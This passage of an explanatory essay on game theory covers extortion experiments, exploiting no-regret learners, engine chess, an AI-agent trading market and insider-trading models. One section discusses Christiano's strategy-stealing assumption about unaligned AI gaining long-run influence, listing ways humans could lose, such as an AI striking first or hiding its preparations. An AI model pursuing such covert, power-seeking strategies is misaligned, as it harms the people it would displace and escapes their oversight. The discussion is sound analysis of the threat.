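|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, which let their opponents outscore them. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program.

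People lost money by resisting extortion. They took home an average of €17.65 after facing strong extortion and €26.78 after facing strong generosity, both including a €10 fee for turning up. Against strong extortion, cooperating 10% less often reduced a person's earnings by 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9 cents.

Some people may not have had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. But the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, and people did learn to cooperate with them. Hilbe and colleagues think that fairness was an important reason, and more than half of the participants said that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

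In a later experiment, by contrast, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with either kind of program. More than half of the extortionate computer players had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. So people in the first experiment probably resisted extortion partly because they thought there might be someone to punish or persuade, and partly because the game was short.

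Other experiments studied extortion between people. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, the attempts destroyed cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which extortioners earned less than generous players unless the rules added a €10 bonus for being competitive. With the bonus at stake, extortioners kept extorting even when their partners resisted at their own expense.

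Extortion also paid when one player had power over the others. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a partner replaced, and 13 of the 29 players in that position became extortioners. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1 cents, while those who did not extort averaged 22.1 cents. A stronger side with other partners available can therefore be the extortioner, but the power to replace a partner does not come from better planning.

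### Keeping the advantage secret

The stronger side can avoid these traps in several ways, most simply by hiding its ability. The paradox of omniscience arises only if Ben knows that Anna can predict him. If he doesn't know, he may swerve out of caution, and she can drive straight. If he drives straight anyway, she can still swerve in time.

Outside zero-sum games, better information can harm its holder in the same way. Seeman credits Jack Hirshleifer, and later Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir, with demonstrating this, and Abraham Neyman with showing that it can't happen if the other players don't know the holder has the information.

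A card game shows the difference between having an advantage openly and having it secretly. A card lies face down and is equally likely to be red or black. Anna names a colour aloud, and then Ben names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Ben does best to name the other colour, and each of them averages $3. If Anna looks at the card while Ben watches, she names the right colour, he copies her, and they get $2 each. If she looks without his knowing, he still names the other colour, and she gets $6.

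Her secret won't last long if she uses it every time. Someone guessing would be right five times in a row only once in 32 attempts, so Ben would soon become suspicious. She could get some answers wrong on purpose, but she would give up some of her advantage. Secrecy therefore works better in a short contest than in a long one.

A player can benefit from pretending to be weak. Seeman describes two students who share the credit for ten questions but can't exchange work before the deadline. Each question requires the answer to the one before. Both students find the first seven questions easy, but the last three would take the weaker student more effort than they are worth. In the only equilibrium, the stronger student does all ten and the weaker one gets full credit for doing nothing. A capable student who could pass for a weak one would get the same benefit.

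Keeping the planner secret does not protect Anna against an opponent who has already committed. If Ben is going to drive straight, whether because he is reckless or because he has no steering wheel, Anna has to swerve whether or not he knows about her planner.

### Committing first, and refusing to yield

The stronger side can also commit first. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem applies to it too, and a planner should be good at finding the best commitment. In Martínez Ordóñez's business example, a monopolist raises costs for the whole industry so far that a competitor would lose money by entering the market. This reduces the monopolist's profit, but leaves it with more than it would earn by sharing the market. It has to act before the competitor is committed to entering, because afterwards the higher costs only hurt them both.

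Martínez Ordóñez notes that military writers usually use "moving first" to mean attacking, while in game theory a player can move first by showing that it can't go back on an announced strategy. A country with a superb planner and a fast army may still struggle to show this, particularly when it is bargaining before a war and its rival doubts that it would carry out a threat that would also hurt the country itself.

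A planner can put its owner at a disadvantage. An owner who always predicts the opponent's move and then plays the best response becomes a follower. To lead, the owner has to choose a strategy before predicting the opponent's move and stick to it even if the planner later recommends giving way. The opponent also has to believe that the owner will stick to it. Commitment can still fail in a game like Chicken, where the two sides crash if they both commit to driving straight.

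In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can be stubborn without being unfair. *Outlearning extortioners* analyses "unbending" strategies, which make greater demands unprofitable for the extortioner. An extortioner who adapts to earn more ends up offering a fair split, but these strategies don't help against one who never adapts. According to Hilbe and colleagues, theoretical work has found that extortioners need to either keep their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents. A fast learner can therefore be at a disadvantage against a slow one.

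The stronger side might instead build a reputation for not yielding. Suppose a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market, so it has no reason to fight in the last town, where there are no later rivals to deter. The same reasoning extends back to the first town, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, so the store's threats should deter nobody. In practice, businesses do fight early rivals to discourage later ones. The backward reasoning fails if rivals see even a small chance that the store would fight at a loss, because each price war then makes the next rival more cautious.

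A reputation works only on someone who can still choose. It can't influence a machine that always drives straight, though it might influence the person deciding whether to build one. Building a reputation also takes repeated contests, and the stronger side may suffer losses in the early ones. If the first contest settles everything, the stronger side can't earn a reputation there and has to bring one from elsewhere.

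## Opponents who learn as they play

A reputation works on rivals who look ahead, but many opponents instead track which actions have worked well so far and repeat them more often. This requires no planning tool and little computation. It protects them almost completely from exploitation in zero-sum games, but it may not in other games, depending largely on how they keep their records.

Suppose Ben plays the same game against Anna for T rounds. After each round he can work out what each of his options would have earned against her move. His regret is the gap between what his best single option would have earned over the whole game and what he actually earned:

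regret = max over b of Σ u(a_t, b) − Σ u(a_t, b_t).

Here a_t and b_t are Anna's and Ben's moves in round t, u is Ben's payoff, and the sums run over all rounds. A learning rule has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

Ben has to randomize to achieve this, because Anna could predict every choice if he always picked the option with the best record. The usual method is exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge. Each option starts with a weight of 1, and Ben picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, he increases the weight of every option that would have won. In the table, Ben plays matching pennies, which he wins when the coins differ, and he doubles the weight of the winning option after each round.

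| Round | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Chance that Ben shows tails | Anna shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Heads |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | Heads |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | Tails |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 | |

Doubling changes an option's weight too sharply for a long game. For k options, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the weight of an option that earns the full h should instead grow by a fraction √(ln k / n). The average regret is then at most 2h√(ln k / n). With three options, payoffs of up to $1 and 10,000 rounds, that is about two cents a round.

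With a rule like this, Ben doesn't need to find a safe strategy in a zero-sum game. Whatever mix of moves Anna ends up playing, the best single reply to that mix earns at least the value of the game, and Ben falls short of that reply only by his regret. In the version of matching pennies where he should show heads with probability 3/8, he could do nearly as well as if he had played that strategy, without calculating the 3/8. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that no opponent can hold such a learner noticeably below the value in the long run.

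A planner can still gain a little from the learner's delays. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) distinguish the gains made while the learner abandons bad options from those made while it catches up with a change of play. At a typical learning speed, both gains grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gain per round approaches zero as the game gets longer.

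### Leading a learner without a contract

When Anna supplied cakes to Ben's café, she needed a binding contract to get her leader payoff, the most she could earn by committing first. If Ben is a no-regret learner, she doesn't need the contract. She can keep to the same random mix, using good ingredients slightly more than half the time, and Ben will eventually see from his records that large orders pay better. Deng and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the game, the planner can get about its leader payoff against any no-regret learner.

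If Anna uses good ingredients 51% of the time, Ben gains only two cents from a large order, and he will take thousands of deliveries to notice. If he uses exponential weights tuned for 1,000 deliveries, Anna earns about $2.55 a delivery, far below the $3.50 she could approach in an endless game. If she uses good ingredients 75% of the time, Ben learns faster and she earns about $3.04. In a short relationship, she has to give up some money to make the benefit of a large order more obvious.

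### Training the learner, then switching

Anna can sometimes do better than she would by leading. The following game is Deng and colleagues' main example, with one payoff set at ten cents. Anna's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben: left | Ben: middle | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna: up** | 0, 0.10 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Anna: down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Anna makes money only when she plays down and Ben plays right. If she commits to down more than half the time, Ben's best response is middle, and she loses $2 a round. If she commits to down half the time or less, she can't average more than zero whatever he does. Her leader payoff is therefore zero.

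Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and in each round Ben plays whichever option would have earned him the most so far. Anna plays up for the first 500 rounds and down for the last 500.

| Rounds | Anna plays | Ben plays | Ben's totals afterwards (left, middle, right) | Anna earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | $900 |

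In the first half, Anna plays so that middle builds up a very poor record for Ben. When she switches to down, middle immediately becomes his best reply, but its new gains take the rest of the game to offset its old losses. Meanwhile he plays right, and she earns $2 a round. Over the whole game, she averages 90 cents a round instead of zero.

Ben made $50 in the first half, lost it in the next 50 rounds and then broke even. By the ordinary measure he has no regret, because no single option would have earned him more than zero over the whole game.

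*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls a learning rule mean-based if it hardly ever picks an option whose total payoff so far is well below the best option's. In a game of T rounds, if an option trails another by more than γT, the rule picks it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Exponential weights and most other standard rules are mean-based, and Anna can use the same plan against all of them. They shift gradually, whereas Ben switched all at once. This takes away part of her gain in a game of 1,000 rounds but very little of it in a much longer one.

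### Keeping a separate record for each option

Ben would have spotted his mistake if he had looked only at the 450 rounds in which he played right. Middle would have earned him $450 in those rounds. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It is the most Ben could have gained by replacing each of his options with another one throughout, for example by playing middle every time he played right:

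swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)],

where π is a rule that assigns a replacement to each option. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every option with the same one.

Hartline explains how to turn an ordinary no-regret rule into one with no swap regret, a construction due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour. Ben runs a separate copy of the rule for each of his options. Each round goes as follows:

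1. Every copy proposes its own probabilities for left, middle and right.
2. Ben finds an overall mix with a special property. If he picks a copy according to the mix and then follows that copy's proposal, he plays each option exactly as often as the mix says.
3. He plays the mix, and each copy records the round's payoffs, scaled down by the probability that Ben gave to its option.

Each round therefore counts in the record of the copy for right only to the extent that Ben was playing right in that round. In Anna's game, that record would have been almost empty when Ben first moved to right. It would quickly have shown middle earning a dollar a round, and Ben would have moved on to middle, where Anna loses $2 a round.

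Deng and colleagues prove that no planner can average noticeably more than its leader payoff against a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds where Ben played left, Anna used some mix of moves. Left must be about his best response to that mix, or he would have swap regret. Anna could have committed to that mix from the start, so she can't have averaged more than her leader payoff in those rounds. The same is true for middle and for right, and therefore for the whole game.

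The argument also explains why Anna could not have beaten her leader payoff in the cake game, where Ben has only two options. With two options, the only replacement rule that ordinary regret doesn't cover is swapping them. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other, so it is small if both of those gains are small. A planner can gain from this kind of training only if the opponent has at least three options.

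Conditions weaker than no swap regret do not guarantee that a learner can hold a planner to its leader payoff. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues show in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) that if some sequence of payoffs leaves a learning rule with swap regret R, there is a game in which a planner can earn R/2 more in total than its leader payoff. They design the game to exploit that regret and give the planner 2^N moves against a learner with N options, so their proof does not show that swap regret matters much in ordinary games.

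The cap can also take a long time to bind. Hartline gives a game in which one mistake costs the learner very little and earns the planner a lot. If the mistake costs Ben one cent and earns Anna a dollar, then with an average swap regret of half a cent for Ben, Anna can still make 50 cents a round, although her leader payoff is zero.

### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues found the same weakness in a market. A seller offers one item per round to a buyer who values it at 25 cents in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the remaining quarter. Only the buyer knows the value in each round. The item is worth 50 cents on average. With a fixed price, the seller makes at most 25 cents a round on average, and setting the price at any of the three values earns that amount.

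Suppose a buyer uses a mean-based rule for 1,200 rounds and keeps a separate record for each value. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges $1.

| Value of the item | What the buyer does after the price rises |
|---|---|
| $1 | Keeps buying and breaks even in each round |
| 50 cents | Keeps buying to the end, because the losses only just cancel the earlier gains |
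| 25 cents | Keeps buying for 200 rounds, then stops |

The seller makes $200 in the first 200 rounds after the price rise, when the buyer always buys, and another $200 in the last 400, when the buyer buys half the time. The total is $400, compared with $300 from the best fixed price. By offering more bids, each with a free period followed by an expensive one, the seller can bring its revenue close to $600, the full value of the items to the buyer. The seller can do this without knowing how often each value comes up.

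A buyer who refuses to bid more than the item is worth does better, because the trick relies on luring the buyer into high bids. The seller can still take advantage of this buyer by accepting only bids of 50 cents or more for the first 400 rounds and then lowering the minimum to 25 cents. A buyer with a value of $1 keeps bidding 50 cents to the end, because that bid has the better record, and the seller makes $350.

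Braverman and colleagues also designed a learning rule that removes the seller's advantage. When the item is worth 50 cents to the buyer, the buyer also checks how it would have done by acting as it does when the item is worth 25 cents. It would then notice that it had stopped buying after round 800 when the item was worth 25 cents. The seller's best long-run policy against this buyer is the fixed price.

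The buyer's private information makes the defence harder than in Ben's game. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret rule for each possible value of that information is not always enough. They define a stronger condition that is enough, but their method of meeting it becomes extremely slow when there are many possible values. They suspect no fast method exists for games in general.

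Some evidence suggests that real buyers learn this way. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertising auctions on the search engine Bing, in which most bidders behaved like no-regret learners. The finding does not show which learning rule they used, or that anyone was exploiting it. But someone who picks a standard rule will probably end up with a mean-based one.

### What the planner has to know

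So far, Anna has known Ben's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) covers the case where she knows only her own and has to infer his from how he plays. If she knows only that his learning rule has no regret, she can't be sure of getting even her leader payoff. The proof uses two games that differ only in Ben's payoffs. Whatever method Anna uses, there is a no-regret rule for Ben that lets her do well in one game but leaves her short of her leader payoff by a fixed amount per round in the other. This can happen because a no-regret rule allows some mistakes, which Ben can use to hide his payoffs.

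Anna can solve the problem if she knows more about Ben's learning rule. Zhang and colleagues show that she can learn enough about his payoffs if he has two options and always shifts toward the one with the higher payoff, or if he uses one of a common family of rules and she knows how large his adjustments are. She experiments for a small part of the game, then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for error.

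Those experiments can take very long against the learners who are easiest to exploit. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies games in which a planner tries to discover its best commitment. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history, so the planner may have to play a new move until it outweighs all earlier play before it can see the learner's reply. If each test has to last as long as all the earlier ones together, twenty tests take over 500,000 times as long as the first. In the same games, the planner can find its best commitment fairly quickly against a learner with no swap regret, but it can get no more than the leader payoff from that learner.

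### How hard the best exploitation is to compute

A planner with full knowledge of its opponent may still be unable to find the most profitable way to exploit it. Deng and colleagues describe the task as a steering problem. A mean-based learner chooses its next move largely from its running totals, and each of the planner's moves shifts those totals. The planner must find the sequence of moves that earns the most as the totals change.

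Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that no efficient program can always find a nearly optimal sequence of moves against a learner that uses exponential weights unless P = NP, which would mean, roughly, that every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt this. The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every distance is 1 or 2, as a game against the learner. A program that always came close to the best total in the game would also find nearly the shortest tour.

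Assos and colleagues left open whether other learning rules were equally hard to exploit. In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to mean-based rules in general, provided that the rules don't adjust too slowly. Letting the planner randomize does not help. In zero-sum games the task is easy, because the planner can play its best response to the learner's current probabilities each round, but it has little to gain in those games.

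These theorems give the weaker side only limited protection. They concern worst-case games, and they rule out getting close to the best possible result, but a planner may still beat the leader payoff. Anna's plan of 500 rounds up and 500 down needs no computer. Assos and colleagues list several cases with efficient solutions, including auctions, contracts, games in which each side has two moves, and learners with very short memories. A planner that can't solve the full problem can also fall back on its leader strategy, which it can calculate quickly if it knows both sides' payoffs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) uses that strategy as the benchmark for a planner with advice about how its opponent learns.

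### When a stronger guarantee earns less

A rule with no swap regret meets a higher standard than one with no regret, but it doesn't always earn more. Brown and colleagues show this with a game between two learners without planners. Here Ben plays Carla, who has no swap regret, and his payoff is listed first.

| | Carla: X | Carla: Y | Carla: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben: top** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
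| **Ben: middle** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ben: bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If Ben has no swap regret either, he averages zero in the long run. If he has only the weaker guarantee, he averages somewhere between zero and $1, so in this game he does at least as well with the weaker guarantee.

One pattern that earns Ben the full dollar has Carla playing Y in half the rounds and Z in the other half. When she plays Z, he plays top two-thirds of the time and bottom one-third. When she plays Y, he plays middle two-thirds of the time and bottom one-third. Middle earns him nothing against Y, while bottom would earn $1, but playing middle makes Y worthwhile for Carla. If he always answered Y with bottom, she would move to Z. He would then do best with top, she would respond with X, and he would earn nothing. Regret doesn't account for these reactions, because it compares Ben's options as if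 Carla's moves would have stayed the same.

Being easy to manipulate can also help a learner who faces a planner. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites contract settings in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable rule. Its own results still favour the stronger guarantee of no swap regret for a learner who doesn't know what the opponent wants. In some games, another rule does at least as well as exponential weights against every possible planner and clearly better against some. No rule has that advantage over a rule with no swap regret.

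### A cheap defence, for one learner at a time

The defence gets much harder when several learners face the same planner. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) give the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner sets the rules and sees everyone's data. Even if each seller has no swap regret, the owner can still profit from manipulating them together. The sellers could prevent this by sharing a secret source of randomness and acting as one player, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues found a joint defence that doesn't need shared randomness, but it requires the sellers to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that any joint defence with the no-regret guarantee requires computation about as hard as this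 in general.

A single learner in a game without private information has a much easier time. Ben needs one record for each of his options instead of one for the whole game, and he doesn't have to know Anna's payoffs or suspect her of anything. But with k options, the best version of the method Hartline describes takes about k times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee. Ben needs 30,000 rounds instead of 10,000 to get his average swap regret down to two cents on payoffs of up to $1.

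In a long game, this removes nearly everything Anna could win by training him. It doesn't reduce her leader payoff, which can be most of what is at stake. In Chicken, she can still drive straight every time until he learns to swerve. If the first collision ends the game, he can't learn from it.

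## What remains when both sides have the planner

Ben can also get a planner as good as Anna's. If their game is zero-sum and its rules treat them alike, neither can then expect to come out ahead. No strategy can guarantee Anna more than an even result, because Ben could use the same strategy and they can't both be ahead. By the minimax theorem, each can guarantee an even result, given a planner good enough to find the strategy.

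Mathematicians call this kind of argument strategy stealing. John Nash invented it in the 1940s for the board game Hex. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a piece anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if going second. If the strategy later required the space that piece occupies, the first player could put a piece somewhere else, because an extra piece never hurts in Hex. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. Since Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have a winning strategy.

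The proof doesn't show what that strategy is. In some games where the argument applies, finding the winning strategy is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The argument also doesn't mean that a player should copy the opponent's moves. A Go player who answers every move with its mirror image can lose the fight for the central point, which has no mirror image. The argument fails in chess because a player sometimes loses only because it is their turn to move.

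Paul Christiano (2019) applies the idea to competition between people and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with theirs, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence must be flexible, so that people can later use it for whatever they turn out to want. In Christiano's example, unaligned AI starts with control of 1% of all resources and people control the rest, so people might hope to decide how at least 99% of the universe's resources are eventually used.

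Jessica Taylor had argued for that conclusion in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit Sum Games*. One way to reach it is to imagine 100 equally strong groups, one of them the AI, dividing a fixed total. Whatever mix of strategies the AI uses, the other 99 groups could each use the same mix, and every group would then average 1%. The contest between the AI and the other 99 together is zero-sum, so by the minimax theorem the 99 have a joint strategy that secures them at least 99% on average, even if they must choose it before they know what the AI will do.

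This protects only a majority. Taylor describes a game in which each player picks an action and the reward goes to those who picked the most popular one. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and 51 of them secretly agree on a number drawn at random. Each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the same number, so the 51 collect more than 99.9% of the reward on average. A side with 49% of the resources and an equally good planner could end up with almost nothing if everyone else combined against it.

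### Where copying fails

Copying an opponent's strategy takes more than an equally good tool. Christiano and others who have debated the assumption mention several other conditions, each of which can fail.

| What copying requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Time to respond | One side destroys the other in a first strike |
| Knowledge of the opponent | One side hides its preparations, or even its existence |
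| An owner who follows good advice | The owner can't understand a subtle strategy, or overrules it by mistake |
| Equal interest in the prize | People who care less about the distant future do less to influence it |
| Equal resilience | People may have to live in sealed bunkers to survive attacks with germs, while an AI would not |
| Strictly opposed interests | One side threatens a disaster that the other can't bear to risk |

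Two gunfighters with the same gun and the same reflexes are evenly matched until one draws. The other can then see that drawing first was the winning strategy, but it is too late to use it. Strictly speaking, the theorem still holds, because the one who didn't draw first could have. But people who don't know they have an enemy won't strike first, and many who did know would refuse to.

In comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai worried that if an AI defers to its owner's judgement, it also carries out the owner's mistakes, and a rival AI without such an owner can take advantage of them. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't have to choose the strategy. The owner can tell the AI to make money and keep the owner in control of the money, and the AI can work out the details. Christiano was more worried about people who give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea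 at the time.

*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* describes a small game in which the players' interests aren't strictly opposed. At most one of Anna and Ben can win. Anna gets 3 if she wins and 2 if Ben does. Ben gets 3 if he wins and nothing if Anna does. If both lose, both get nothing. Anna has a button that ends the game, with a 60% chance that she wins and a 40% chance that both lose. She can press it, surrender, or pass it to Ben, who then has the same three options, except that pressing it gives him the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

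If Ben gets the button, he will press it, because pressing earns him 1.8 on average and passing earns him 1.5. Anna would then average 1.2. Surrendering gives her 2, more than the 1.8 she could get by pressing the button first, so she surrenders and Ben wins outright. Both have the same button and the same odds, but Ben wins because he would rather risk ruin than lose, and Anna can't copy that without changing what she wants. She would do worse if Ben had the button first, because he would press it immediately and leave her with an average of 1.2.

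In the discussion of this game, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that such situations are possible but thinks they are exceptions. In his view, competition for resources in the distant future is close to zero-sum if people can get AI to do what they intend and mostly care about those resources.

### Chess when everyone has an engine

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the sport's international federation lets them use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes what happened to the competition in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The table shows how the margin of victory shrank.

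| Event | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5th world championship final, 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | 12 more wins than losses |
| North American Invitational, 1996 | Jon Edwards | 9 more wins than losses |
| 32nd world championship final, 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | 2 more wins than losses |
| 33rd world championship final, 2022–2025 | Ten players | Shared title |

Edwards reports that strong correspondence chess events now regularly end without a single win. One of his own wins in the 32nd World Championship final was due to a clerical error. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, members of the US Chess forum found that only the player in last place had won or lost more than two games. One member checked a couple of that player's losses with an engine and found the final positions level, so the player had probably dropped out for reasons unrelated to the positions.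 Another member recalled a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

The players in these events differed, so the margins alone don't prove that engines were responsible. But Edwards also used modern engines to check the games he had been proudest of, and found serious errors in almost all of them. Earlier champions won because their opponents made mistakes that an engine would now prevent. Most correspondence players can now afford a desktop computer powerful enough for the job, so they don't need a cluster like Topalov's. They also have databases of millions of games and tables of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces.

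For a while, players could still win by adding their own research to the engine analysis that everyone had. In 2017 Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a twelfth move he had prepared before the game. People and engines had overlooked it because a short search suggests that it loses a piece. Such chances have become rare since engines began to use neural networks. Edwards thinks people may still gain small advantages by manoeuvring at length in positions with locked pawns, because the benefit comes too late for an engine to foresee. He tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov. It took him 37 moves to provoke one pawn advance. Provoking the next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

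When both sides have strong planners, the result moves towards the value of the game. In chess from a level start, that value seems to be a draw. Other games and starting positions favour one side. If two perfect players played Hex, whoever went first would always win. The dealer in limit hold'em would keep the advantage of dealing, and a chess player with an extra rook and a comparable engine would almost always beat Leela. A planner therefore lets the weaker side remove the opponent's planning advantage, but any advantage in resources or position remains and may even count for more.

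### A market where some planners were weaker

Everyone in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings had a planner, but some people had a better one. The company recruited 69 of its staff in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Its AI model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene once trading started.

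Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned about the different models, and which run was real, only after completing a survey. The real run, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to hand over the goods.

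In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling. On average, having Opus raised the price by $2.68 for a seller and lowered it by $2.45 for a buyer, so switching both sides of a sale from Haiku to Opus would raise the price by only 23 cents.

When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 difference overstates the harm to buyers with Haiku, because the two groups of deals involved different items. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item, a buyer with Haiku paid $2.45 more. That is still a lot in a market where half of the items sold for $12 or less. Anthropic warns that its estimates for identical items might also be too high if Opus was better at picking which deals to pursue.

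The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to its results, so people could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

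A side has to know it is behind before it tries to catch up. Chess players find out when they lose, but someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't see that a better agent would have got $65. However, Anthropic's participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums. Companies that make thousands of such deals would have more reason and more data to compare prices.

### Two traders with the same secret

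Financial markets show what happens when rivals with equal planners compete for the money of people who have none. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, introduced the standard model. It has three kinds of trader:

- An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, which is v.
- Noise traders buy or sell a random number of shares, u, for reasons that have nothing to do with v.
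- Market makers see only the total order and set a price at which they break even on average.

The insider in the model has better information, but a planner could give its owner a similar advantage. The owner might work out the value of a share from published accounts whose implications other readers have missed.

The market has two parameters. σv is the standard deviation of the share's value and measures how uncertain everyone but the insider is about that value. σu is the standard deviation of the noise traders' order and measures how much random trading there is to conceal the insider's order.

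Suppose everyone starts by expecting the share to be worth p₀. If the insider orders x shares, the market makers set the price

p = p₀ + λ(x + u),

where λ is the amount by which each extra share in the total order moves the price. The noise traders' order averages zero, so the insider expects to earn (v − p₀ − λx) on each of x shares. This profit is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), an order that moves the price halfway to the true value on average. Buying more would make every share too expensive. The market makers know that the insider reasons this way, and they break even only if λ = σv/(2σu). The insider's average profit is then ½σvσu. All of it comes from the noise traders, who tend to push the price up when they buy and down when they sell.

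If the standard deviations are $10 a share and 1,000 shares, σvσu is $10,000 and the insider earns $5,000 on average. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the total profit when N traders all know the true value:

total profit = σvσu × √N / (N + 1).

| Informed traders | Total profit in units of σvσu | Total in the example | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
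| 1 | 0.50 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 0.47 | $4,714 | $2,357 |
| 10 | 0.29 | $2,875 | $287 |
| 100 | 0.10 | $990 | $10 |

With one rival, the original insider earns 53% less, although the two together earn only 6% less than the insider did alone. Both would earn more if they both traded less, but neither has a reason to hold back, because the other would take the profit. Both still make money, unlike two equal players of matching pennies, because they are trading against people who lack their information.

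Exclusive knowledge is worth much more over many rounds of trading than in the single round above. The sole insider in Kyle's model trades a little at a time, so the price approaches the true value gradually and reaches it only at the end. If the same amount of random trading is spread over a day of continuous trading, λ stays constant at σv/σu, twice its value in the single round, and the insider earns about $10,000.

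With two insiders, more rounds have the opposite effect. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that traders who know the same secret compete so aggressively that most of it gets into the price very quickly. Both would earn more by trading slowly, but each can take now whatever profit the other leaves for later. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, the price reveals the secret immediately. Orders then no longer move the price, so the insiders make no profit from the noise traders. In the example, two traders would earn almost nothing from a secret that would earn one trader about $10,000 in a day.

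This depends on both traders having exactly the same information. *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) describes the case where they have different estimates, each with its own errors. An aggressive order then reveals more to the rival than to the market makers, because the rival can combine it with their own estimate. So both traders become cautious and wait for the other to reveal information. After a certain point, the price can be less accurate than it would have been with a single insider.

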